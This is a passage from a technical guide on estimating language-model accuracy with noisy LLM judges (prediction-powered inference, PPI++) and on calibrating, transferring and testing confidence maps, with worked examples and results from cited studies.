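The difference C − A is 1 for 7 of the 100 answers, −1 for 6 and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.01 and the estimate is again 0.70. The variance of the difference is 0.13 − 0.01² = 0.1299, compared with 0.21 for the human label. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.2139/2000 + 0.1299/100) = 0.037.

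A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ. It starts from the human average and adds λ times the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on the 2,000 answers and its rate on the 100 that a person labelled. The best λ here is 0.65. If the judge accepted 74 of the 100 answers but 69% of the 2,000, the person probably received an easy sample, and PPI++ would lower the human average by 0.65 × 0.05, or about 3 percentage points. The PPI++ estimate has a standard error of 0.034, the same as 185 human labels would give without a judge.

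### Better judges and more human labels

The gain from PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's label and the true one:

$$\rho^2=\frac{(b-a)^2\mu(1-\mu)}{q(1-q)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\mathrm{PPI++}})=\mu(1-\mu)\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{N}\right]$$

where n is the number of human-labelled answers and N the number the judge labels, including those n. In the example ρ² is 0.48, so the judge explains about half of the variance in correctness. The other half shrinks only with more human labels. Even an unlimited supply of judge labels would make the 100 human labels worth no more than 193.

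The next table gives standard errors at 70% accuracy, with 2,000 answers that only the judge has labelled.

| | Human labels alone | Corrected judge | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, b = 0.9, 100 human labels | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Better judge: a = 0.05, b = 0.95 | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Worse judge: a = 0.4, b = 0.8 | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| First judge, 400 human labels | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.018 |

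With the worse judge, the correction more than doubles the standard error, and plain PPI also increases it. PPI++ gives the judge less weight, so it does slightly better than the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, with PPI++ at least as precise as PPI, and PPI more precise than the correction. The paper also shows that when the human and judge labels are both yes or no, no standard estimator can beat PPI++ without further assumptions.

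The variance formula also gives the best way to split a budget. If a human label costs r times as much as a judge label, the best number of judged answers per human-labelled answer is √(r·ρ²/(1 − ρ²)). For this judge, this is about 10 if r is 100 and about 21, the ratio in the example, if r is 500.

With unlimited judge labels, the correction beats human labels alone only if ρ² exceeds 0.5, which is equivalent to a condition stated by Lee and colleagues. Even in the easiest case, where half the answers are right, a judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must be right more than 85% of the time to meet this condition. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. These results concern only the correction, and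 a judge that fails the condition can still be useful in PPI++.

### Evidence from real judges

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and the methods used human labels for a random tenth of them. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had judge gaps of 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the correction, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++.

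PPI++ clearly beat the correction, but the comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes split about evenly, the usual 90% interval for that estimate is 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges may not have helped at all. That would not be surprising with such small gaps.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate AI output for occupational tasks, found no consistent gain from adding judge predictions to workers' ratings. It reports a median ratio of the standard deviations of 1.00 and wider intervals at every labelling budget. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes a regression on public data in which 2,000 true labels alone beat two methods that added predicted labels.

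PPI++ also has to estimate λ from the human labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that a human sample too small to estimate the accuracy well is also too small to assess the judge reliably. Under a standard approximation for normally distributed data, the judge helps only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 with 100 human labels, which most judges should exceed, but 0.35 with ten.

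### When the correction misleads

PPI needs human labels from the same population of answers as the judge labels. Suppose the 100 human labels come from an earlier version of the model that was only 50% accurate. The judge's average on that version's answers was 0.55, which is 5 points too high, so PPI subtracts 5 points from 0.69 and gives 0.64. The correction still gives 0.70, because it uses the old labels only to estimate a and b. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its higher variance.

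The advantage disappears if a and b change. If the judge accepts 30% of the new model's wrong answers instead of 20%, it accepts 72% of all answers, and the corrected estimate is 0.52/0.7 = 0.74, which is 4 points too high. The error in the judge's average was only 3 points, but the correction divides it by the judge gap, so with a gap of 0.2 it would become 15 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison between two models. The paper compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The table gives Gemma 3 12B's lead in percentage points.

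| | Maths, Mistral | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead into a large deficit, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points when Mistral Large was the judge. Its gap was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Separate error rates removed the false confidence but widened the interval to −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the lead by 9 or 10 points. It relies mostly on the human labels when the gap is this small, so an unrepresentative sample of those labels could be one explanation for the overstatement.

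The problem was harder to detect in advance in the maths results. Both judges had moderate gaps for both models, and the intervals for the difference in gaps included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear deficit where the models were practically tied. Fiedler advises reporting a, b and the judge gap for every model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the gap is small or differs between models. PPI++ does not remove the need for separate labels, since Fiedler shows that adapting it to share them turns it into the same correction.

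*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses a judge's estimated error rates in a hypothesis test of a model's performance. The test allows for the judge's mistakes and limits the chance of a false positive.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to improve on PPI++ by limiting the values a and b can take. Their constrained maximum-likelihood method estimates μ, a and b together by maximising the probability of the observed labels. A human-labelled answer adds log(μb) to the log-likelihood if it is correct and the judge accepts it, log((1 − μ)a) if it is wrong and the judge accepts it, and so on. An answer that only the judge has labelled adds log q if accepted and log(1 − q) if rejected, where q = a + (b − a)μ. Without the limits on a and b, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

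The limits are 75% credible intervals computed from the human labels. In the example, the judge accepted 6 of 30 wrong answers and 63 of 70 correct ones, so a must lie between about 0.14 and 0.30 and b between about 0.85 and 0.93. With fewer human labels, the limits are wider.

Fixing a and b at exact values would cut the standard error from 0.034 to 0.014 if the values were right. But fixing b at 0.95 when it was really 0.90 would make the estimate more than 4 points too low, however many labels one collected. Using intervals for a and b is a compromise between this gain in precision and this risk of bias.

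The method lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% on toxic-comment classification and unsafe-response detection, equivalent to adding ten human labels to every hundred. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group lowered it by up to 30%, equivalent to adding about 43 labels per hundred. The gains were largest with few human labels. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only fixed values of a and b, not intervals estimated from the same labels used for the fit. The limits add no outside information, so the 9% is best seen as the benefit of regularisation. The larger gain comes from accounting for differences in the judge's reliability across answers.

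### From one average to a calibration map

With histogram binning, the extension is easy: apply PPI in each bin. With Platt scaling, one can apply it to the log loss ℓ, where p is the map's probability:

$$\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i}\ell(p_i,A_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j}\bigl[\ell(p_j,C_j)-\ell(p_j,A_j)\bigr]$$

The first sum runs over the N′ answers that only the judge has labelled, and the second over the n human-labelled ones. The bracket simplifies to −(C_j − A_j)z_j, where z_j is the predicted log-odds, so only answers on which the person and the judge disagree contribute to the second sum. Platt scaling makes z linear in the slope and intercept, so the loss stays convex. It also stays convex when the judge's terms are multiplied by a weight λ between 0 and 1.

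The earlier example, where accuracy rises linearly from 30% to 70%, shows roughly what this could achieve. The figures are Platt scaling's excess Brier score, in thousandths, with the same judge, 100 human labels and 2,000 judge labels.

| Labels used | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.7 |
| Judge labels, uncorrected | 3.9 |
| Judge labels, corrected with estimated a and b | 3.2 |
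| PPI | 3.2 |
| PPI with the best λ | 2.6 |

The correction does better against PPI here than it did for a single average. If the error rates are constant, the 2,000 judge labels determine the slope of the map quite precisely, and errors in â and b̂ mostly shift its overall level. PPI does not assume constant error rates, so its estimate of the slope also depends on the 100 human labels.

That caution helps if the judge is biased towards high-scoring answers. The judge described earlier was 5 points too high on the upper half and 5 too low on the lower half, and the correction made both errors larger. PPI instead adjusts the estimate for each half by the average difference between the human and judge labels in that half, so both estimates are right on average. With only 50 human labels in each half, though, these adjustments have standard errors of about 5 points.

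No published work seems to test such a combined fit on language-model uncertainty scores, though the components exist separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues' framework covers logistic regression, and so in principle Platt scaling. *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration* (2026) develops theory for using predicted labels to help estimate a whole regression function, and finds that even biased labels are useful if their relationship to the true labels is easy to learn. Hanada and Futami fit whole maps, but from noisy labels alone. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) fits a map from a prediction score to human labels, but uses it only to estimate an average. The numbers in the table are therefore calculations that nobody has checked on real answers.

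### Which answers to send to people

Labelling a random sample is safe, but it uses many human labels on answers whose correctness is hardly in doubt. Chen and colleagues outline an extension of their estimator in which the chance that a person labels an answer depends on the answer. Let h be the chance that an answer is correct given its raw score and the judge's label, and let π be the chance that a person labels it. The part of the variance that depends on π is proportional to the average of h(1 − h)/π. For a fixed number of human labels, this part is smallest when π is proportional to √(h(1 − h)).

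For the judge in the example, Bayes' rule gives:

| True correctness rate at this score | Judge accepts: h | √(h(1 − h)) | Judge rejects: h | √(h(1 − h)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 0.47 | 5% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 82% | 0.39 | 11% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.15 | 53% | 0.50 |

Human labels are most useful for answers on which the score and the judge disagree. A high-scoring answer that the judge rejects should get a human label over three times as often as one it accepts. Choosing answers by the judge's label alone helps much less. In the original example, people would label 60 accepted and 40 rejected answers instead of about 69 and 31, which lowers the variance by only about 4%.

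Because h is unknown at first, the rule has two stages. In the first, people label a random sample of perhaps 50 answers, spread over the whole range of scores, to give a rough estimate of h. The second stage selects the remaining answers for human labelling at random, with probability proportional to √(h(1 − h)), and weights each human label by 1/π when fitting the map. Every answer needs some chance of selection, including high-scoring ones that the judge accepts, because only human labels can reveal mistakes that the model and the judge share.

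## Reusing a fitted map on new questions, topics and models

Reusing a fitted map avoids the expense of new labels, but the map can fail on new questions for two reasons. The true correctness rate m(s) may differ, so that answers with the same score are right more or less often than before. Or m(s) may be unchanged, but the new scores fall in a range where the calibration set had few labels.

The earlier example shows the second problem. A Platt map fitted to a hundred stated confidences between 60% and 95% had a slope of 0.70. Near the average score, the 95% interval for the map's output is about 41% to 61%. At a stated confidence of 30%, the map gives 12%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 38%, and even that interval assumes the S-shape still holds so far from the data.

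A change in m(s) is harder to notice because it can happen even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives every answer either a high or a low score. The calibration set has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, but users later ask 400 easy questions and 600 hard ones.

| | Calibration set | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| High score, easy | 510 of 600 correct | 255 of 300 correct |
| High score, hard | 50 of 100 correct | 150 of 300 correct |
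| High score, all | 80% | 67.5% |
| Low score, easy | 100 of 200 correct | 50 of 100 correct |
| Low score, hard | 20 of 100 correct | 60 of 300 correct |
| Low score, all | 40% | 27.5% |

The map returns 80% and 40% for the two scores, which was perfectly calibrated on the old mix of questions. On the new mix, both values are 12.5 points too high, although accuracy on each kind of question at each score has not changed. Hard and easy questions can get the same score, so the fitted map depended on how many of each were in the old mix.

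If the calibration questions are marked as easy or hard, importance weighting recovers the new rates exactly. Here it counts each easy answer half and each hard answer three times, which makes 1,000 labels about as informative as 500 unweighted ones. If the questions are not marked, the new overall accuracy (51.5%) is nearly enough to recover them. Lowering both log-odds by 0.62 makes the average prediction match that accuracy, and the map then gives 68% and 26%.

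Estimating the new accuracy from the scores alone is riskier. The standard label-shift correction assumes that correct and wrong answers each keep their old distribution of scores. It would estimate an accuracy of 42% from the fall in high scores and leave the map 9 or 10 points too low.

### Transfer among TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA

Srey and colleagues fitted Truth AnChoring and CUE, the corrector that also reads the question, on one dataset and tested them on another. The results below are for Ministral-3-8B, averaged over ten raw scores. The "source accuracy" column is a calculation of the ECE from predicting the source dataset's accuracy for every answer. It uses the accuracies inferred earlier from the noise experiments (46% on TriviaQA, 39% on SciQ and 20% on PopQA).

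| Fitted on → tested on | ECE, raw | ECE, Truth AnChoring | ECE, CUE | ECE, source accuracy | AUC change, Truth AnChoring | AUC change, CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA → SciQ | 33.1 | 13.3 | 31.6 | 7 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| SciQ → TriviaQA | 27.1 | 12.6 | 4.7 | 7 | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 35.3 | 26.0 | 31.7 | 26 | +0.2 | +6.2 |
| SciQ → PopQA | 35.3 | 16.7 | 23.4 | 19 | −6.0 | −4.1 |
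| PopQA → TriviaQA | 27.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 26 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| PopQA → SciQ | 33.1 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 19 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Average | 31.9 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 17 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Truth AnChoring cuts the average ECE by 13.9 points and CUE cuts it by 10.3, though CUE does better on both transfers into TriviaQA. Its 4.7 after fitting on SciQ is probably luck, since CUE only reaches 15.8 when fitted on TriviaQA itself. (The paper gives Truth AnChoring's average AUC change as +0.24, but that is the sum of the six changes. Their mean is +0.04.)

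The average includes some poor transfers. A map fitted on TriviaQA has an ECE of 26.0 on PopQA, compared with 13.8 for a map fitted on PopQA. In the reverse direction, the ECE is 20.6 instead of 9.6. Srey and colleagues attribute this to PopQA's questions about rarely mentioned entities. The source-accuracy column suggests more simply that the transferred maps kept roughly the source's level of accuracy. On average, they are no better calibrated than a constant carried over from the source, although unlike a constant they can still rank answers.

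CoE-R accounts for most of the 6-point drop in average AUC from SciQ to PopQA. Its AUC on SciQ is 35, so the map learns to reverse it. On PopQA its AUC is 72, and reversing it gives 28. This 45-point loss on one score lowers the average by about 4.5 points.

### A borrowed map or sixteen new labels

Afrin and Shihab (2026) ran a larger test in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, with 1,176 transfers among eight tasks that included maths, code and summarisation. The raw scores were language models' ratings, from 0 to 1, of a small model's answers. Most of the correctness labels came from fixed rules, such as unit tests for code. The table covers the main 448 transfers, which used eight small open models as raters.

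| Map | Fitted on | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | 24 answers, other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt with label-shift correction | 24 answers, other task | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature | 24 answers, other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 answers, new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers, new task | 0.243 | 9% |

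Temperature scaling fitted on sixteen labels from the new task outperforms every reused map. But it barely improves on ignoring the ratings and predicting 50% for every answer, which has a Brier score of 0.250. It does well here largely because it pulls overconfident ratings towards 50%.

The evidence for using new labels is stronger with better raters. With four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw Brier score was 0.299. A borrowed Platt map raised it to 0.317, while one fitted on sixteen new labels lowered it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding scores were 0.232, 0.284 and 0.180. However, the borrowed maps were fitted on only 24 labels, which is too few for a reliable fit even without a change of task, and a fifth of the main Platt fits came out almost flat. A borrowed map fitted on a thousand labels might do better.

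Importance weighting made no difference in the main transfers. A classifier could perfectly separate the text of the old and new tasks, so the calibration set had no answers resembling the new ones to weight more heavily.

### Adapting a map with little data from the new topic

Few-shot recalibration comes from Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*. The name is misleading, because the few examples are questions without correctness labels. The labels come earlier, from many other topics:

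1. Collect the model's labelled answers, sorted by topic.
2. Build 20,000 artificial mixtures, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology, and compute each one's precision curve, the accuracy among all answers above each confidence threshold.
3. Fine-tune a second language model, LLaMA-7B, to predict that curve from 20 unlabelled questions. The training loss penalises predicting too high a precision five times as heavily as predicting too low a one.
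4. For a new topic, give this second model 20 questions and convert its curve into a calibration map.

The conversion only needs counts. If 60 answers score above 0.8 with a precision of 90%, and 100 score above 0.5 with a precision of 75%, then 54 of the 60 and 75 of the 100 are correct. The 40 answers scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 therefore include 21 correct ones, an accuracy of 52.5%.

| ECE | PaLM 2 Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM 2 Large, XNLI |
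|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| Temperature, all topics pooled | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| Temperature, 20 labelled examples | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| Few-shot recalibration, 20 unlabelled | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |

XNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. The gain on PaLM 2 is about one percentage point. The 20-label baseline is weak because it chose the temperature by expected calibration error (ECE), which is very noisy on 20 answers. Most test mixtures also recombined training topics. Ten XNLI topics were new, and on these the method found a confidence threshold that achieved 90% precision in 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for one curve shared by all topics.

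*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) also needs only questions from the new task. A small network predicts a temperature for each question from the language model's internal activations, and these predictions are averaged over the task. Training the network requires labelled answers from a range of tasks, and performance improved sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten.

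On MMLU, with each subject held out in turn, Thermometer cut the ECE of LLaMA-2-Chat 7B from 0.260 to 0.078. A single temperature fitted on the other 56 subjects gave 0.119, and one fitted on all of the held-out subject's own labels gave 0.062. Thermometer did better than a temperature fitted on the subject's own labels when there were fewer than about 30 of them. Its advantage over the shared temperature was smaller in Brier score, which fell from 0.191 to 0.166 with the shared temperature and to 0.162 with Thermometer.

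*BUDDY* instead combines a large source set with a small sample from the new setting, the target. It fits an ensemble of calibrators on the source, corrects groups of answers with separate temperatures, then refits with more weight on source examples that a classifier scores as similar to the target. The two sets must come from the same task and overlap, and the tasks in Afrin and Shihab's test did not meet this condition. *BUDDY*'s abstract reports consistent gains on multiple-choice and open-ended questions but does not specify whether the target sample needs correctness labels.

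Most later methods avoid reusing a map fitted on other topics. DACA and SupportCal, described earlier, need only the new questions and a base model. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues feed the chat model's answer to its base model and use the base model's average token probability as the confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests another label-free method with calibration and test questions in different languages, and reports an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. One variant of the method, which relied on token probabilities, did worse than the raw scores when calibrated on one maths dataset and tested on another.

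| Method | Needed beforehand | Needed from the new topic |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot recalibration | Labelled answers from many topics | About 20 questions, no labels |
| Thermometer | Labelled answers from ten or more tasks | Questions, no labels |
| *BUDDY* | Large source set, same task | Small sample, labels not specified |
| DACA, SupportCal, BaseCal | A well-calibrated base model | Questions, no labels |
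| Refitted temperature or Platt map | Nothing | Sixteen labels or more |

No method in the table can guarantee calibration without labels from the new topic. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two possible topics that look the same until someone labels the answers. In one, the model is right 25% of the time, and in the other 75%. Any method without those labels must give both topics the same probability, so it is at least 25 points off on one of them.

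The score must also still rank correct answers above incorrect ones on the new topic. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level, on biomedical questions that were much harder than usual. It argues that methods such as RAPCal cannot help there because they rely on the ranking staying the same when the topic changes.

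### Good overall calibration can hide bad groups

A map can be wrong for some users even before the questions, topics or model change. In the example of easy and hard questions, the original map was perfectly calibrated overall, but someone who asked only hard questions would have found that half of the answers marked 80% were right.

Real models show the same cancellation. Li, Khandelwal and Guu found that a model with an ECE of 0.02 on five MMLU subjects combined had a higher ECE on each one separately, and that LLaMA-65B's ECE was lower on all of MMLU than on most individual subjects. Part of that difference comes from sample size, since chance can produce an ECE of up to about 0.10 with 100 questions in ten bins. But they report the same pattern on XNLI, which has larger samples.

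Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied the idea to language models, with the example of a score that is too low for questions about state capitals and too high for citations to mathematics papers. The usual algorithm repeats one correction:

1. For each group and each predicted probability, compare the prediction with the group's accuracy.
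2. Find the combination where the squared gap, multiplied by the share of all answers it covers, is largest.
3. Replace the prediction for those answers with their accuracy, and repeat until the remaining gaps are small.

In the example's calibration set, the first correction changes the probability for high-scoring hard questions from 80% to 50%. These questions account for 10% of the answers, so the Brier score falls by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. After three more corrections, the map has a separate probability for each kind of question at each score, so the later change in the mixture of questions doesn't worsen its calibration.

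Answers can also be grouped by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) did this for Qwen3-8B in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, after calibrating the scores within each topic. Among computer-security answers with a calibrated confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% when it hadn't. The first group has only about 34 answers, but its accuracy is 26 points below the average confidence, which is hard to explain by chance.

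| Brier score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary binning brings most of the improvement, but the groups add a real gain. Fedorova and colleagues also applied each predictor to the other benchmarks. Each predictor did best on its own benchmark, and those that used reasoning groups transferred well. With only a hundred labels, though, the data can support little more than one intercept per topic, shrunk towards a common value.

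### New model versions, prompts and sampling settings

A new model version can change both the scores and their relation to correctness. On PopQA, for example, CoE-C's relation to correctness is reversed for Gemma-2-9B but not for Qwen3-4B, so a map fitted for Qwen would give Gemma's wrong answers higher probabilities than its correct ones. Models of the same family may be more alike. Shen, Das and colleagues found that temperatures predicted from LLaMA-2-Chat 7B also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a predictor of agents' success to new agents and finds agent-specific calibration errors even within one benchmark.

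Changing the prompt can matter as much. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, moving an answer into the model's own message raised confidence by 16 to 18 points. In the example of a hundred stated confidences, a shift of about that size, from 80% to 95%, would change the map's output from 39% to 65%. Rewording can also prevent software from reading the score. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the software could not read between 2% and 11% of ratings, depending on which of several prompts with the same meaning was used, and it replaced each unreadable rating with 0.5.

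Sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, changes agreement scores. (It is separate from the temperature in a calibration map.) Suppose the model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% at a sampling temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 84% and 16%. Although the model itself is unchanged, average agreement on Canberra rises by 14 points.

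### When to refit

Any change to the model version, prompt, sampling temperature, number of samples or software that reads the scores is a reason to refit the map, or at least to check it on new labels before relying on it. A change of judge is also a reason, because the map was fitted to the old judge's correctness labels.

When none of these has changed, the distribution of raw scores is the easiest thing to monitor. In the first example, the share of high scores fell from 70% to 60%, which about 170 unlabelled answers would usually reveal. Such a shift justifies labelling a sample, but it does not measure the harm. In Afrin and Shihab's main test, the raw score's Brier loss on sixteen new labels reliably predicted how well a borrowed map would work, but the distance between old and new score distributions did not.

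Stable scores and stable accuracy don't guarantee that a fitted map will stay calibrated either. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration can degrade under a shift even where accuracy partly holds. Afrin and Shihab construct an extreme case in which answers scored 25% go from being correct 25% of the time to 75%, while answers scored 75% do the reverse. The score distribution and overall accuracy stay the same, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 50 percentage points.

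The most useful labelled check compares the average prediction with accuracy on a random sample of recent answers, since calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the two. About 100 labels would give an 80% chance of detecting the 12.5-point gap in the first example, while a 5-point gap would take about 650. Proving that a map has failed is harder. Afrin and Shihab's formal test, which uses cautious bounds, detected only 13% of the maps that were more than 10 points off, even with 1,024 labels. They recommend using scarce labels to refit the map instead.

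With a few dozen labels, adjusting the intercept and keeping the old slope is usually enough, unless the score appears to have reversed or stopped working, judging by its AUC on the new answers. Anything derived from the map, such as an interval, needs its own check. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), applying a map for chatbot ratings to a new collection of votes raised the average error only from 23.0 to 23.9 rating points. But the 90% intervals built on the old data covered the true value only 71.2% of the time, and recomputing their width from the new data raised coverage to 94.0%.

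## Testing the calibration on held-out questions

A fitted map partly fits the random quirks of its calibration set, so it looks better calibrated on those answers than on new ones. A fair test needs a test set, meaning labelled answers not used to build the map. The test set must be large because one answer cannot show that a probability was wrong. Srey and colleagues list the correct answer "Pinocytosis" as a failure of their method because the map lowered its confidence from 63% to 42%. But if 42% of the answers with that score are correct, 42% was the right probability.

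### Running the test

1. Group related questions, then split the groups at random between the calibration set and the test set. Paraphrases, questions about the same entity and repeated answers to one question all stay together.
2. Count as calibration data every label used to fit the map, to stop its training, or to choose a score, a map or a setting.
3. Put the most reliable labels in the test set.
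4. Before looking at the test labels, write down the metrics, the bins and the treatment of unreadable scores.
5. Fit the base-rate predictor and Platt scaling on the same calibration labels, and test every map on the same answers.
6. To compare methods, repeat the fitting over many random draws of the calibration set. To approve one fitted map, test that map.

If a model answers each question several times, randomly splitting the answers can put the same question in both the calibration and test sets. Suppose a model answers 500 questions five times each, and a random 80% of the 2,500 answers go in the calibration set. Then 99.8% of the test answers have at least one other answer to the same question in the calibration set. If the calibration questions happen to be easy, the test questions are the same easy ones, so a map that is overconfident on other questions passes the test. A corrector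 that takes the question as input, such as CUE, could also memorise which questions the model gets wrong. Nikas and colleagues avoided a similar leak by keeping all rewrites of a sentence on the same side of the split.

Shared entities cause a milder version of the problem. A model that has no information about an obscure novelist will probably miss every question about her. Linking questions through a very common entity, such as the United States, could join most of the data into one group, so it makes sense to link only through rarer ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the usual metrics ignore variation in wording. Comparing a map's probabilities across paraphrases within the test set checks whether they change with wording, and it requires no extra labels.

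Labels used for early stopping, as in Truth AnChoring, are the easiest to overlook when counting the labels used. Hanada and Futami's full procedure uses four separate samples: one to estimate the judges' error rates, one to fit the maps, one to choose among them and one for the final test.

Clean labels matter most in the test set, because a clean test set will reveal when wrong labels have damaged the calibration map, while wrong test labels can hide the damage. An example from Srey and colleagues shows how a reference answer can mislead. Asked which model of the atom is often called planetary, the language model answered "Rutherford model". The answer was labelled incorrect because the reference is "Bohr model", although people use the name for both. The map cut the confidence from 69% to 27%, which is an improvement only if one accepts the label.

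The test needs a rule for unreadable scores because the choice of rule can change the result. Nikas and colleagues treated a response without a valid answer and confidence as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. Afrin and Shihab replaced unreadable scores with 50%. If 5% of responses are unreadable and wrong, the first rule adds 0.050 to the Brier score and the second adds 0.0125.

Repeating the fit on different draws of labels shows how much the calibration error varies by chance. With 32 labels and a model that is right half the time, the base-rate predictor's ECE averages 7.0 points but exceeds 15 points in 11% of draws.

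### Why a perfect map has a positive ECE

ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy never cancel out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated map spreads its predictions evenly from 0 to 1, and the n test answers fall into K bins of equal width. Each bin holds about n/K answers. In a bin where the prediction is p, the gap between accuracy and confidence averages zero and has a standard deviation of

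$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)K}{n}}$$

The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation. The average of √(p(1 − p)) as p runs from 0 to 1 is π/8, or 0.39. Averaging over the bins therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{8}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} \approx 0.31\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

With ten bins, this perfect map has an expected ECE of about 4.4 points on 500 test answers and still 1.4 points on 5,000.

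A constant prediction has much less of this bias because it fills only one bin. If a model is right half the time and the map always gives 50%, the expected ECE on 500 answers is 1.8 points. Both maps are perfectly calibrated, but the constant one will usually have the lower measured ECE, even though it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Srey and colleagues use ten equal-width bins and do not give the size of their test sets, so it is hard to tell how much of their average ECE of 7.6 points after calibration comes from this bias.

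The bias also depends on how accurate the model is. With 500 test answers, a perfectly calibrated map has an expected ECE of 3.2 points if its predictions are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, but only 0.8 points if they are spread evenly from 90% to 100%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that this effect could make more accurate image models look either better or worse calibrated, depending on the number of bins.

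Estimates of calibration error are less biased for badly calibrated maps, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a large gap. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirms that the bias grows as the true error shrinks. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 subsets of each size from 771 WinoBias sentences, which test for gender bias, and computed the ECE of DeepSeek-8B, a badly calibrated model, on each subset. The average fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because the larger subsets share many sentences. With 500 fresh sentences, it would be about 0.013.

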